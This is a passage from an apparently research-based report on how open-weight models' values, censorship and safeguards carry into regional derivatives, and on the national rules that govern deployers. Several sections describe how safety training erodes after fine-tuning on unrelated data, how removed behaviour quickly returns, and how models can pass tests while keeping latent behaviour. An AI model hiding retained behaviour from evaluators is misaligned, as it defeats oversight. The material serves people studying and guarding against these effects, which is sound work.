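Ji and colleagues' formula implies that if the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the chat-tuning data, a little further training should disturb the chat tuning about a thousand times as much as it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining. The proof treats the model as if it learned all the datasets together, whereas developers train in stages. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical pattern, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the proof's main weakness. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect drift but can't predict how much a real release will drift.

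Ji and colleagues tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more of the original tuning started out better but got worse faster. The decline then slowed, as one would expect if the models were nearing their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in versions that had seen more pretraining text. However, local fine-tuning seldom contradicts the earlier training as directly as these experiments did.

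*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) is closer to ordinary practice, since it fine-tuned finished chat models to update their knowledge. The models' scores on an instruction-following test fell by about 8 to 15 points, while skills that came mainly from pretraining barely changed. The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it tended to decline after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9.

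This only partly helps a developer who wants to get rid of a release's values. The model drifts back toward whatever it learned from web text, not toward the values of the local community. That text may include the state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues found.

Behaviour that fine-tuning seems to have removed can also return quickly. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models towards a behaviour, then away from it, then towards it again. The models began the last stage with about the same scores as before any of this training, but the longer the first stage had been, the faster they picked the behaviour up again. The effect appeared for safe replies, harmful replies and the tone of film reviews. A local developer might therefore train away a parent model's political answer, see it disappear from the tests, and find that later training on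 similar text brings it back.

Huang and colleagues also derive an equation for the pull away from a newly learned behaviour, which they call the rebound force. In its simplest version:

rebound = (1 − S) × N₂ − S × N₁

S is the probability that the model gives the desired kind of reply. N₁ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words in desired replies, so it is higher when those replies vary less. N₂ is the same sum for undesired replies. If a desired reply can start with any of four equally likely words, N₁ is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If it always starts with the same word, N₁ is 1. With S at 0.9 and N₂ at 0.25, the rebound is −0.2 when the first word varies and −0.875 when it is fixed. A negative rebound is a pull away from the desired behaviour, so that pull is more than four times as strong when the first word is fixed.

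The researchers tested this with four sets of safe replies, ranging from a fixed template to deliberately varied wording. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster. The forces are too complex to measure in a real model, so the experiment supports the prediction without confirming the whole equation. If a regional project teaches its values through one repeated template, its model will probably lose them sooner than if the project uses many different conversations.

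### Refusals in Japanese models built on Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, compared open models from China, Japan and the West. They asked the models 300 questions in Simplified Chinese about the political system, national security and territorial unity. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to check whether models follow China's rules on AI. They then searched the answers for refusals, such as "I cannot answer", and reservations, such as "As an AI language model".

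| Models | Refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |
| Japanese model C | 11.0% |
| Japanese models A and B | 0% |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8% |

The nine Qwen models in the test ranged from 29.7% to 67.0%. Model D is within that range, while A and B are far below it, so retraining can remove this behaviour or leave much of it in place. Ito and Takaguchi withheld the Japanese models' names, so readers can't compare each one with its own parent. All four had undergone continued pretraining on Japanese text, and the researchers couldn't tell why the results differed so much.

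The version a developer starts from may be part of the explanation. Ito and Takaguchi list 19 Japanese models built on Qwen or DeepSeek. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Japanese company Abeja started from Qwen's chat version, while an early model from another company, rinna, started from a base version. A developer who starts from the base version doesn't get the refusals that Alibaba added in chat tuning.

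Refusals are an imperfect measure of political leanings. Some of the questions ask for help with something improper, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model could refuse for reasons unrelated to China. Llama 2 13B refused or hedged on 21.3% of them. A model can also repeat the official line without using any of the phrases in the search. Model C called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and model D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found that a Qwen model modified to remove its refusals still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

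The test also used only Chinese. Someone who uses these models in Japanese might see less of the inherited behaviour, though Abeja's answers show it can appear in Japanese too.

### Abeja and NurAI

The China Media Project, a research group, looked for the same kind of inheritance by reading answers closely. Its study *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues and funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and derivatives made elsewhere. The researchers called short statements of the official position "hard propaganda" and normal-looking answers that played down criticism or arranged the facts in China's favour "soft propaganda".

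They found such answers in models from all ten companies. But one guided answer was enough to count against a company, and the researchers didn't estimate how common these answers were. They repeated a question three times only when they had reasonable doubts about the first answer. They also judged for themselves what was soft propaganda, which is harder to recognise than a slogan. The study is therefore good evidence that inheritance happens, but weak evidence of how often users would notice it.

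Abeja, which received 100 million yen (about $647,000) in Japanese government grants to develop new models, built its model on Qwen2.5. When researchers asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and then gave the Chinese government's denials. One answer named Alibaba Cloud as the model's developer and included the sentence "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government."

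The model's answers also depended on how a question was worded. When the researchers used the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japanese control. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it claimed that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times.

The mention of Alibaba Cloud is a strong sign that some of Alibaba's chat tuning survived, because a Japanese company would be very unlikely to teach its own model to say this. Abeja may never have trained the model on topics like Xinjiang, which a factory assistant rarely has to discuss. Colville and colleagues add that removing these answers takes time, money and knowledge of China that most developers lack.

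NurAI mixes inherited and local values. Its Malaysian developer, Zetrix, built it on DeepSeek V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff and presents it as the first "Shariah-aligned" language model. It uses material from Islamic scholars across Southeast Asia. When the researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

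Colville and colleagues think the typing error made the model revert to its original training. That would make sense if Zetrix's adaptation worked for the question as people normally write it but not for a slight variation. However, they don't report how often the apostrophe changed the answer, and a single change could be due to chance.

NurAI's answers on gay rights depended partly on the language of the question. When asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's positions, it emphasised the suffering of LGBT people, but in Malay and Indonesian it urged them to "turn towards Allah" and reform themselves. When a user identified as LGBT and asked how to protect their rights, NurAI answered in both English and Malay that such actions were not permissible in Islam. The local values therefore shaped at least some of its English answers too.

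The two sources of values can be hard to separate. When prompted in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, NurAI responded that doing so would conflict with an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle. That position could come from DeepSeek, but Malaysia's government also follows a one-China policy.

Most of the models in the study ran without their companies' online safeguards, but NurAI was available only as a hosted service, so its answers may reflect web searches or hidden instructions as well as the weights. Hosting made a difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model in the study. The downloadable version closely followed official positions, while the version on the company's website drew on outside sources and gave balanced answers to some of the same questions.

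Local developers can also add their own political restrictions. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5 that gave the facts in English about alleged abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Alibaba, which made Qwen2.5, had no obvious reason to train it to do this, so the university's own training is the likelier source.

### Values that arrive through training data

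A derivative can also pick up values from a model whose weights it doesn't inherit. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training four Qwen models and two Llama models on the output of its reasoning model, R1. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six on 10,030 sensitive prompts and gives an example in which a distilled model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refused to discuss the subject. Ko cites this research as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to models trained on its output. Someone who checked only who developed the parents of the two Llama-based models would find an American company and could miss DeepSeek's influence.

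Bhatia and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. They fine-tuned the small Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model. The share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. They think this is probably because the OpenAI model in those conversations tended to give neutral answers or avoid taking a side.

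Regional developers often use other companies' models to write or judge their training data, as the SEA-LION and Apertus teams did. A full account of a model's origins would have to include these models as well as the one whose weights the developer started from.

### A Ukrainian model, a Russian model and their shared parent

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested whether a model made for Ukraine rejects Russian propaganda more firmly than a model made for Russian speakers. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and three of its derivatives: Lapa, for Ukrainian; Saiga, for Russian; and MamayLM, a Ukrainian model from INSAIT, an institute in Bulgaria.

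The researchers chose ten wartime disputes, including whether Ukrainians and Russians are one people, whether Ukraine's government is a Nazi regime and whether Russian forces committed atrocities in Bucha. For each, the model divided 100% between a factual position and the Russian narrative. In a structured prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments before giving its percentages. In a conversational prompt, they asked only for a short summary of each side before the percentages. They used both prompts in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with no system prompt.

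With structured prompts in Russian, the average support for the factual position was:

| Model | Intended for | Support for the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukraine | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | General use | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukraine | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian speakers | 78% |

Lapa gave the Russian narrative the higher probability on six of the ten disputes. Its results were better in the other two languages, but still 12 points below the four-model average in Ukrainian and 9.5 points below it in English. Saiga was above the average in all three languages.

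Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but they base it on one Ukrainian model. MamayLM, also built for Ukraine, did almost exactly as well as Saiga on these prompts. Its advantage disappeared with conversational prompts in Russian, where it scored about average and 6.5 points below Gemma. The results show that a Ukrainian label doesn't guarantee resistance to Russian propaganda, but not that adapting a model for Ukraine tends to weaken that resistance.

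The percentages also measure more than political sympathy. On the claim that Ukraine is a Nazi regime, Lapa gave 30% to the factual position and Saiga 95%, although both listed similar facts. Saiga labelled the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate views in a historical debate. A model could treat them that way without favouring Russia if it followed the instruction to be neutral more literally. Gemma contradicted itself on whether Ukrainians are a distinct people. In the structured Russian prompt, it wrote that the evidence that they are was much stronger, but gave that position only 35%. In the conversational prompt, it gave the same position 75%.

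Kamińska and Klynina did not inspect the training data, but they suggest that Lapa's may have contained little political argument and Saiga's more journalism and criticism of propaganda. They also suggest that, when prompted in Russian, Lapa may fall back on what Gemma learned from Russian text. However, if Lapa had reverted to Gemma's finished chat behaviour, it should have scored nearer 70%. It could have reverted further, towards Gemma's pretraining, as Ji and colleagues' theory predicts, but nobody tested Gemma's base version here.

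On Russia's annexation of Crimea, all four models assigned exactly 75% to the factual position in the structured Russian prompt, and two gave word-for-word identical answers. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the large amount of legal writing on the subject. A simpler explanation is that the models inherited the answer from their shared parent model, since local training may not have changed it.

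### Safeguards that nobody meant to change

A release's safeguards, such as its refusals of harmful requests, mostly come from post-training, so later fine-tuning can weaken them too. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models to give safe replies and then fine-tuned them on Alpaca's everyday instructions. The models became less safe even though the new data had nothing to do with safety. They lost safety faster when the original safety training had used a narrow range of replies, as also happened with fine-tuning on harmful data.

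*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the most disruption to training examples whose replies differ greatly from what the tuned model would have written. A dataset in a language or style that the parent model handles badly could contain many of these. If so, the projects that most need local training might also put their safeguards at the greatest risk, though this would need testing on real regional datasets.

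Other changes can affect what a model refuses to answer. Colville and colleagues describe cases in which developers removed a Chinese model's political censorship, but some of it returned when they compressed the model to fit a smaller computer. Deployers should therefore test the exact file they plan to use.

A developer who improves a model's Tamil or adds a community's norms will usually test only those changes, and so could miss that the model now complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. Comparing the model's safety before and after training, in every language it will be used in, would catch many such changes. But Huang and colleagues warn against judging by behaviour alone, because a model can pass the tests while keeping a trace that makes the old behaviour easy to relearn. Their experiments used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and only supervised fine-tuning, so the effect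 could differ in larger models or after DPO.

### What a releaser can publish to make values replaceable

A local developer can replace a release's values more easily if they have access to the training stages that produced them. The base model is still the most useful single file, but a developer who starts from it has to train it to converse, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Intermediate checkpoints, the weights saved after each training stage, let researchers identify which stage introduced a value. For instance, researchers could use them to find which part of Alibaba's post-training gave Qwen its strong preference for China. Ji and colleagues were able to test the effect of more pretraining because the developers of TinyLlama, a small open model, had published checkpoints from several stages of pretraining.

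The choice of checkpoint matters because supervised fine-tuning may set more of a model's values than preference tuning does. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions early, and preference tuning on standard datasets usually changed them little. The chosen and rejected replies in those datasets expressed nearly the same values. Zhang and colleagues also found that candidate replies were similar to one another. A developer who starts from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and redoes only the preference tuning might therefore keep most of the releaser's values. To change them, the developer may also need the base model and the supervised fine-tuning data.

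Bhatia and colleagues found that preference tuning could reshape a model's values when they built a dataset whose chosen and rejected replies took clearly different positions. If the releaser publishes its preference data, a local developer can replace the pairs about contested questions and keep the rest. The Lisbon hospital, for example, could rewrite the pairs about bereavement without collecting new ones about arithmetic. The releaser should also publish the instructions given to annotators or judge models, since these explain why one reply was preferred.

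A local developer who has the releaser's safety examples might also be able to restore weakened safeguards with little extra training. Huang and colleagues found that models relearn a behaviour faster when they are trained again on the same kind of data.

The recipe also matters, because the same data can have different effects under different training methods. Bhatia and colleagues trained on one standard preference dataset with three algorithms. Support for action on climate change rose by 27 percentage points with SimPO, 20 with PPO (a common algorithm for RLHF) and 1 with DPO. They describe the changes from this dataset as small overall, but 27 points could matter a great deal to a deployer. A usable recipe would give the algorithm, its settings, the order of the stages and any models merged in at the end. If it left out the merged models, a developer could replace every contested example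 in SEA-LION's data and still bring back some of Meta's values in the final merge.

Bhatia and colleagues began with base models, so their results don't show how well the same methods would overwrite the values of a finished chat model. A university or a national broadcaster could plausibly afford the computing for a run as short as the Apertus team's charter stage, at least for a small model.

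## Who can set limits on what deployers change?

A company that hosts its own model can enforce limits on how customers change it. A releaser who publishes the weights can only ask deployers to respect such limits. Enforceable limits on open-weight models therefore come mostly from laws that bind the deployer, and these laws differ between countries. Most proposals for customization still include a floor, meaning behaviour that no deployer is supposed to be able to change.

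### Layers of limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, set out a floor as the top layer of a larger scheme. They distinguish restrictions, which are things a model must not do, from requirements, which are things it must do, such as presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis. Their scheme has three tiers:

1. **Immutable restrictions** cover content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, written child sexual abuse material and threats of violence. The model provider must build these in.
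2. **Optional restrictions and requirements** reflect the values of whoever releases, controls or hosts the model.
3. **Tailored requirements** are the user's own preferences.

A lower tier can never override a higher one. A parish could have its chatbot offer prayer, and a parishioner could ask it to keep the prayers short, but neither could switch off the restriction on threats. Kirk and colleagues propose that the model refuse most requests that break a top-tier rule, though it could respond to a request that breaks a second-tier rule with a warning or an offer of support instead.

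*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the argument, ties the top tier more closely to formal regulation. Below that tier, each organisation sets its own limits. One developer might let users adapt a model to far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only more centrist positions. Users can then choose anything that the law, the organisation and the technology all permit.

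The top tier depends on the jurisdiction, so a model that anyone in the world can download is subject to several top tiers. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no full set of principles for assigning risks to tiers. They suggest, for example, that models might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values. Setting such a limit is also a choice of values. Many people would accept this one, but China's regulators hold models to "socialist core values" instead.

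### What could conflicting communities agree to forbid?

A model that had to avoid everything any community forbids could hardly discuss religion, politics or sex. If the releaser forbids only what every community forbids, the list is much shorter and more likely to be accepted.

Help with violence would almost certainly be on that list. Suppose a man writes that he wants to hurt his sister for marrying outside their faith, and asks how to get her alone. Hardly any institution that deploys chatbots would openly defend helping him. Institutions would agree less about violent fiction, police training or armed resistance to an occupying army. The rule could be narrowed to practical help for someone who wants to hurt a particular person, but it would still cover a parent asking about smacking a child, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others.

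Limits on advice about leaving a religion are much harder to set. Suppose a woman writes, "I no longer believe, and I don't know how to tell my parents." A secular counselling line would want the model to help her plan the conversation, while a religious deployer might want it to encourage her to speak to a cleric first. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to change one's religion, but Saudi Arabia abstained from the 1948 vote on it partly for that reason, and some countries still punish apostasy. Many religious deployers would reject a floor that required the model to help her leave, and secular deployers would reject one that forbade such help.

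A mosque and a humanist association might still agree on narrower rules. The rules could forbid the model to threaten her or to encourage her family to do so. They could also require it to warn her if leaving her religion might put her in legal or physical danger, and to tell her when it is answering from a religious perspective. Both groups could plausibly accept these rules because each could still recommend what it believes, though a government that prosecutes apostates might not accept them.

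Requirements are harder to combine than restrictions. If a model refuses to answer, it satisfies any number of restrictions at once, however unhelpful that is, but it fails a requirement to warn someone.

### What a releaser can do after publication

A host can review each customer's settings before they take effect, as Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues proposed for their safety configs. Kirk and colleagues recognised in 2023 that this kind of control does not cover open models such as Meta's first LLaMA. A releaser can still train minimum safeguards into the weights, though these protect users from careless deployers much better than from determined ones.

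A releaser can also write limits into the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 is fairly restrictive, while Apache 2.0, which covers Alibaba's Qwen3 and Portugal's Amália, is permissive:

| | Llama 4 licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A list that includes violence, terrorism and harassment | None |
| Very large companies | Need Meta's permission if they had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out | No special terms |
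| Credit | Products must display "Built with Llama" | Copies must keep the licence and copyright notices |

Meta's terms forbid a deployer from building a tool for planning attacks, but they probably allow a chatbot that presses a doubting believer to return to the faith, unless the pressure amounts to harassment. The Apache 2.0 licence forbids neither, though the attack-planning tool would probably be illegal.

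If a deployer breaks the Llama licence, Meta can end it and require the deployer to delete the model. But Meta first has to find out, which is difficult if the derivative is private, and may then have to go to court. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. The licence won't stop someone planning an attack, though a hospital with a legal department will probably take its terms seriously.

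Permissive licences can also leave users unaware of where a model came from. Colville and colleagues note that the licences on Chinese open models don't oblige a company to disclose which model its product uses. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who distributes copies of the model to include its notices, but someone who uses a chatbot on a website never receives a copy.

Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, inform deployers but do not bind them. AI Singapore's warning that one of its SEA-LION models had not been aligned for safety helps careful deployers, but others can ignore it. A usage policy has more force when downloaders must agree to it, as with Apertus, but it is then as hard to enforce as a licence.

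Platforms that distribute models can remove them or restrict access. Kirk and colleagues cite GPT-4chan as an example of malicious use. Its creator fine-tuned an open model on posts from a notoriously abusive section of the forum 4chan, and Hugging Face later blocked downloads. The model became harder to find, but people who already had it could keep using and sharing it. A cloud company has more power over a derivative that runs on its machines because it can shut the service down. A deployer that runs the model on its own hardware can avoid both the platform's restrictions and a cloud shutdown.

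### China tests the service before launch

Chinese law applies to the organisation that offers a model to the public, even if someone else trained it. The main tests are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including incitement to separatism, harm to the national image and the promotion of violence. Another nine concern discrimination, such as discrimination based on beliefs or gender.

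The standard includes three tests of a model's answers:

| What the test checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused every question could pass the first two tests, because a refusal contains no forbidden content, but it would fail the third. However, the third test does little to limit refusals on any single subject. Its question bank must cover beliefs, customs, history and several other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each, so one subject could make up as little as 4% of a 500-question bank. A model could refuse every question about beliefs, including how to tell one's parents about losing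 faith, and still pass if it answered nearly everything else.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so a deployer can't meet it just by filtering the answers afterwards. This gives Chinese developers a reason to train the required behaviour into the weights, and when they publish those weights, deployers abroad get that behaviour too. CEIAS suspects that such rules also explain why some Chinese models bring official positions into answers about other countries.

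The catalogue entry for the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, lists it as recommended, but in practice it supports a compulsory approval process. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* describes this process for foreign companies. Tools for a company's own staff are generally exempt. A company that fine-tunes an open model for a public service, or hosts one itself, needs a full filing with the regulator. A company that adds instructions to an approved model through its provider's interface may need only a lighter registration. Chinese deployers therefore have a reason to customize with a system prompt instead of further training.

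The regulator had reported 988 completed filings and 598 registrations by 30 June 2026, compared with 611 and 306 in CEIAS's figures for November 2025. Supervision continues after approval. People's Daily Online's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes a four-month campaign that included checks on registration and safety reviews. Guidance from September 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, requires providers to immediately report incidents such as serious breaches of core socialist values if there are five in 24 hours or if they affect more than 10,000 users.

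China's rules for chatbots that offer continuing emotional support took effect in July 2026. The rules require the chatbots' training data to align with core values, according to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*. A company that offered the public a bereavement companion in China could therefore have to defend its choice of training data as well as its model's answers.

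### The EU counts computation, not values

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. These duties don't prescribe how models answer questions on religion or politics. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

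Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

The regional projects show how high the threshold is. A common estimate of training computation is

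computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Further training doesn't change a model's parameter count, so the share of computation it adds depends only on the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the SEA-LION team added 200 billion, or 1.3%. Training Apertus 1.5 added about 4 trillion tokens to a model trained on 15 trillion, or roughly 27%. Even if an outside company had done that work, it would have stayed below the threshold. The charter stage, which dealt with values, took a tiny fraction of that computation.

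A deployer could therefore reverse a release's values without becoming a model provider under EU law. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold is meant to identify a significant change in what a model can do or the risk it poses. Computation is a reasonable rough measure of capability but a poor measure of changes in values, because those changes can require little computation.

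A modifier who can't estimate the computation used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. For models without systemic risk (the EU's term for the possibility of very large-scale harm), the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which an 8-billion-parameter model would reach after training on about 700 billion tokens. A modifier who exceeds the threshold normally has duties only for the modification, but must meet all the systemic-risk obligations if the model has systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

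The original releaser's duties depend partly on the model's licence. Models under free and open-source licences can be exempt from some duties if they pose no systemic risk. The licence must allow use, modification and distribution without commercial restrictions, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta's licence restricts use by very large companies, which would probably disqualify Llama 4 from the exemption.

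Some EU rules do bind deployers directly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban applies both to deployers who use a system for this purpose and to companies that put a system on the market without reasonable safeguards against such use. This is close to a minimum standard that most cultures would accept, and a permissive licence doesn't exempt a deployer from it.

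Chatbots must also identify themselves as automated systems, but users may still not know whose model is behind the chatbot. Colville and colleagues call this a significant gap, because Europeans could receive Chinese government narratives from a chatbot with a European brand. Rules for high-risk uses, including education and employment, have been postponed to December 2027.

### The United States sets conditions on what agencies buy

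Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

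The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance telling agencies to put the principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. Vendors may therefore need a model card to sell to the federal government, even though private deployers can ignore it. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

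The order doesn't stop a church or a political party from deploying a model aligned with its own views. It could still affect them, because a releaser that wants federal customers has a reason to make the default values of its one release acceptable to the government.

The exception for visible judgements could help with customization. A stance might comply if it is written into a system prompt that users can read, but might not if it is trained into the weights without disclosure. People also disagree about what counts as ideological. The order's only named example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so vendors have little guidance on how an agency would treat a conservative leaning.

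### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose a company publishes a chat model and three deployers use it unchanged, one as a public chatbot in Shanghai, one as a museum guide in Lisbon and one as a research assistant for an American federal agency. A user asks each chatbot whether Taiwan is a country.

If the model calls Taiwan an independent country, the Shanghai service's answer would probably count as undermining national unity. If it has been trained to call Taiwan an inalienable part of China, that answer could pass in Shanghai, but the American agency might have to reject it as an ideological judgement that the developer built in without telling users. EU rules on general-purpose models don't require either answer. A refusal would be safest in Shanghai but would fit poorly with the American principle of truth-seeking. Setting out the competing claims and who makes them would suit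 the agency better, though a Chinese reviewer might object to treating the question as open.

Other national laws create similar conflicts. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while American law generally protects it. Thailand punishes insults to its king. If a released model applies that kind of restriction everywhere, it can refuse users in other countries, as Llama 4 Maverick did in Australia.

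A releaser could avoid many of these conflicts by keeping contested national positions out of the shared weights and leaving deployers to add what their own law requires. This would burden the Shanghai company more than the museum in Lisbon. The museum could fine-tune the model without taking on a model provider's duties, while the company would probably have to retrain it to meet the 90% pass mark, and would need a full filing. Alternatively, the releaser could publish and test a separate version for each market, but anyone in Lisbon could still download the Chinese version.

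These laws do less to settle what the model should tell the woman who has lost her faith. A Chinese service could refuse to answer her and still pass its tests. EU rules on general-purpose models don't specify what advice to give her, and the American order would matter only if she were using a model bought by a federal agency. In most cases, the deployer would decide whether the model helps her tell her parents or suggests that she speak to a cleric.

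## Does customization settle whose preferences count, or pass the question on?

Customization settles part of the question and passes the rest to whoever does the customizing. People with different values no longer have to agree on one set of answers, and many of them get a model that suits them better. But a parish, company or ministry that adapts a model still has to decide whose preferences count among the people it serves, and some of them can't easily go elsewhere.

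### The case for leaving it to communities

Some writers on AI alignment assume that people who reasoned well, with enough time and information, would agree on what is right. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and reject it. They point out that many disagreements persist however much education or information people have. Christianity holds that each person has a soul and Buddhism denies it, and further discussion seems unlikely to change that. They argue that societies hold together anyway because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep such disagreements from turning violent.

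Leibo and colleagues want different communities to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits the wider society sets. They would divide authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The provider of a shared model would maintain basic safeguards, and downstream developers would adapt the rest.

Advocates of customization also have a practical argument. A developer who doesn't know where a model will be used has to make its behavior acceptable in the strictest setting. A joke that works in a comedy-writing tool could be unacceptable from technical support, so a model that must suit both ends up bland. A system prompt can tell one model which job it is doing, but that is already a form of customization.

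Communities that govern themselves may treat some members badly, and the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's answer relies on people's freedom to leave. *The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains the book's metaphor, in which society is the sea and associations are the islands. Each island sets its own rules, and those who object may leave. The society is liberal because people can move between islands, even if life on some of them is strict.

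Exit looks easier with chatbots than with churches, since changing chatbots can take a few minutes and leaving a church can mean losing one's family. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, use the example of an AI assistant that won't help its user buy meat. If the user can buy the meat some other way, the people who set the assistant's values haven't coerced anyone, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. But if everybody has to shop through that assistant, they may well have coerced people.

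Open-weight models help here by making alternatives cheaper to offer. A Catholic who dislikes the parish chatbot can use another, and dissatisfied parishioners can build their own from the same release, without first needing worldwide agreement about prayer.

### Counting the people a default misfits

A small calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose two countries of equal size disagree about whether a condolence message should mention religion by default. In the first country 70% of people want it to, and in the second 70% don't. A default misfits anyone who would have preferred the other one.

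| Who shares a default | People it misfits |
|---|---|
| Both countries | 50% |
| Each country | 30% |
| Each community, if support for the national default is 90% in one half of each country and 50% in the other | 30% |
| Each community, if support is 95% in one half and 45% in the other | 25% |

National defaults help 20% of people overall, but dividing the countries further may achieve nothing. In the third row, the national default is a poor fit for 10% of one community and 50% of the other, which averages 30% again. The communities differ a great deal, but neither has a majority against the default, so holding a vote in each wouldn't improve the total.

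In the last row, one community has a 55% majority for the other default and switches to it. The misfits are now 45% of that community and 5% of the other. The total falls by only five percentage points because 27.5% of the country's population gain a default they prefer, while 22.5% lose one.

With two options and a majority vote in each group, the general rule is

share misfitted = sum over groups of (group's share of people × share of that group in its minority)

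Dividing people into smaller groups reduces this sum only when the new groups have different majorities. Countries may often have the same majority, given how alike the five in Zhang and colleagues' survey looked. If 55% of people in each of two countries wanted the religious default, separate national votes would give the same result as a joint one.

The count also weights every misfit equally, so someone who finds a condolence message slightly too pious counts as much as someone whose chatbot gives advice that exposes them to violence. A community could therefore reduce the number of misfits while making the worst ones more serious.

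### Deployers who change nothing

If most deployers keep the default values of the model they download, the releaser still decides for most users. Nobody has a reliable count of how many do, but deployers often have little reason to examine those values. A company that builds a booking assistant will test whether it books the right room, and may never learn how it talks about death. People also tend to keep defaults in other settings, such as pension plans in which their employers enrol them automatically.

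The same thing can happen one step later, when users choose between services. Levy Daniel (2026), in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, expects people in the region to keep choosing the dominant models over Latam-GPT if it can't compete with them. Few people would then use a model with Latam-GPT's values, even though one is available.

The best reply is that keeping a default can be a choice, as it was for the many people in Zhang and colleagues' survey who picked Llama's ordinary response over the alternatives. A deployer who has compared several models and kept the original values has used the freedom that customization offers. This argument is weaker for deployers who never knew they had alternatives to compare. Publishing a plain description of a model's default values would help them more than another technical method of steering it.

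### Someone still has to combine the preferences

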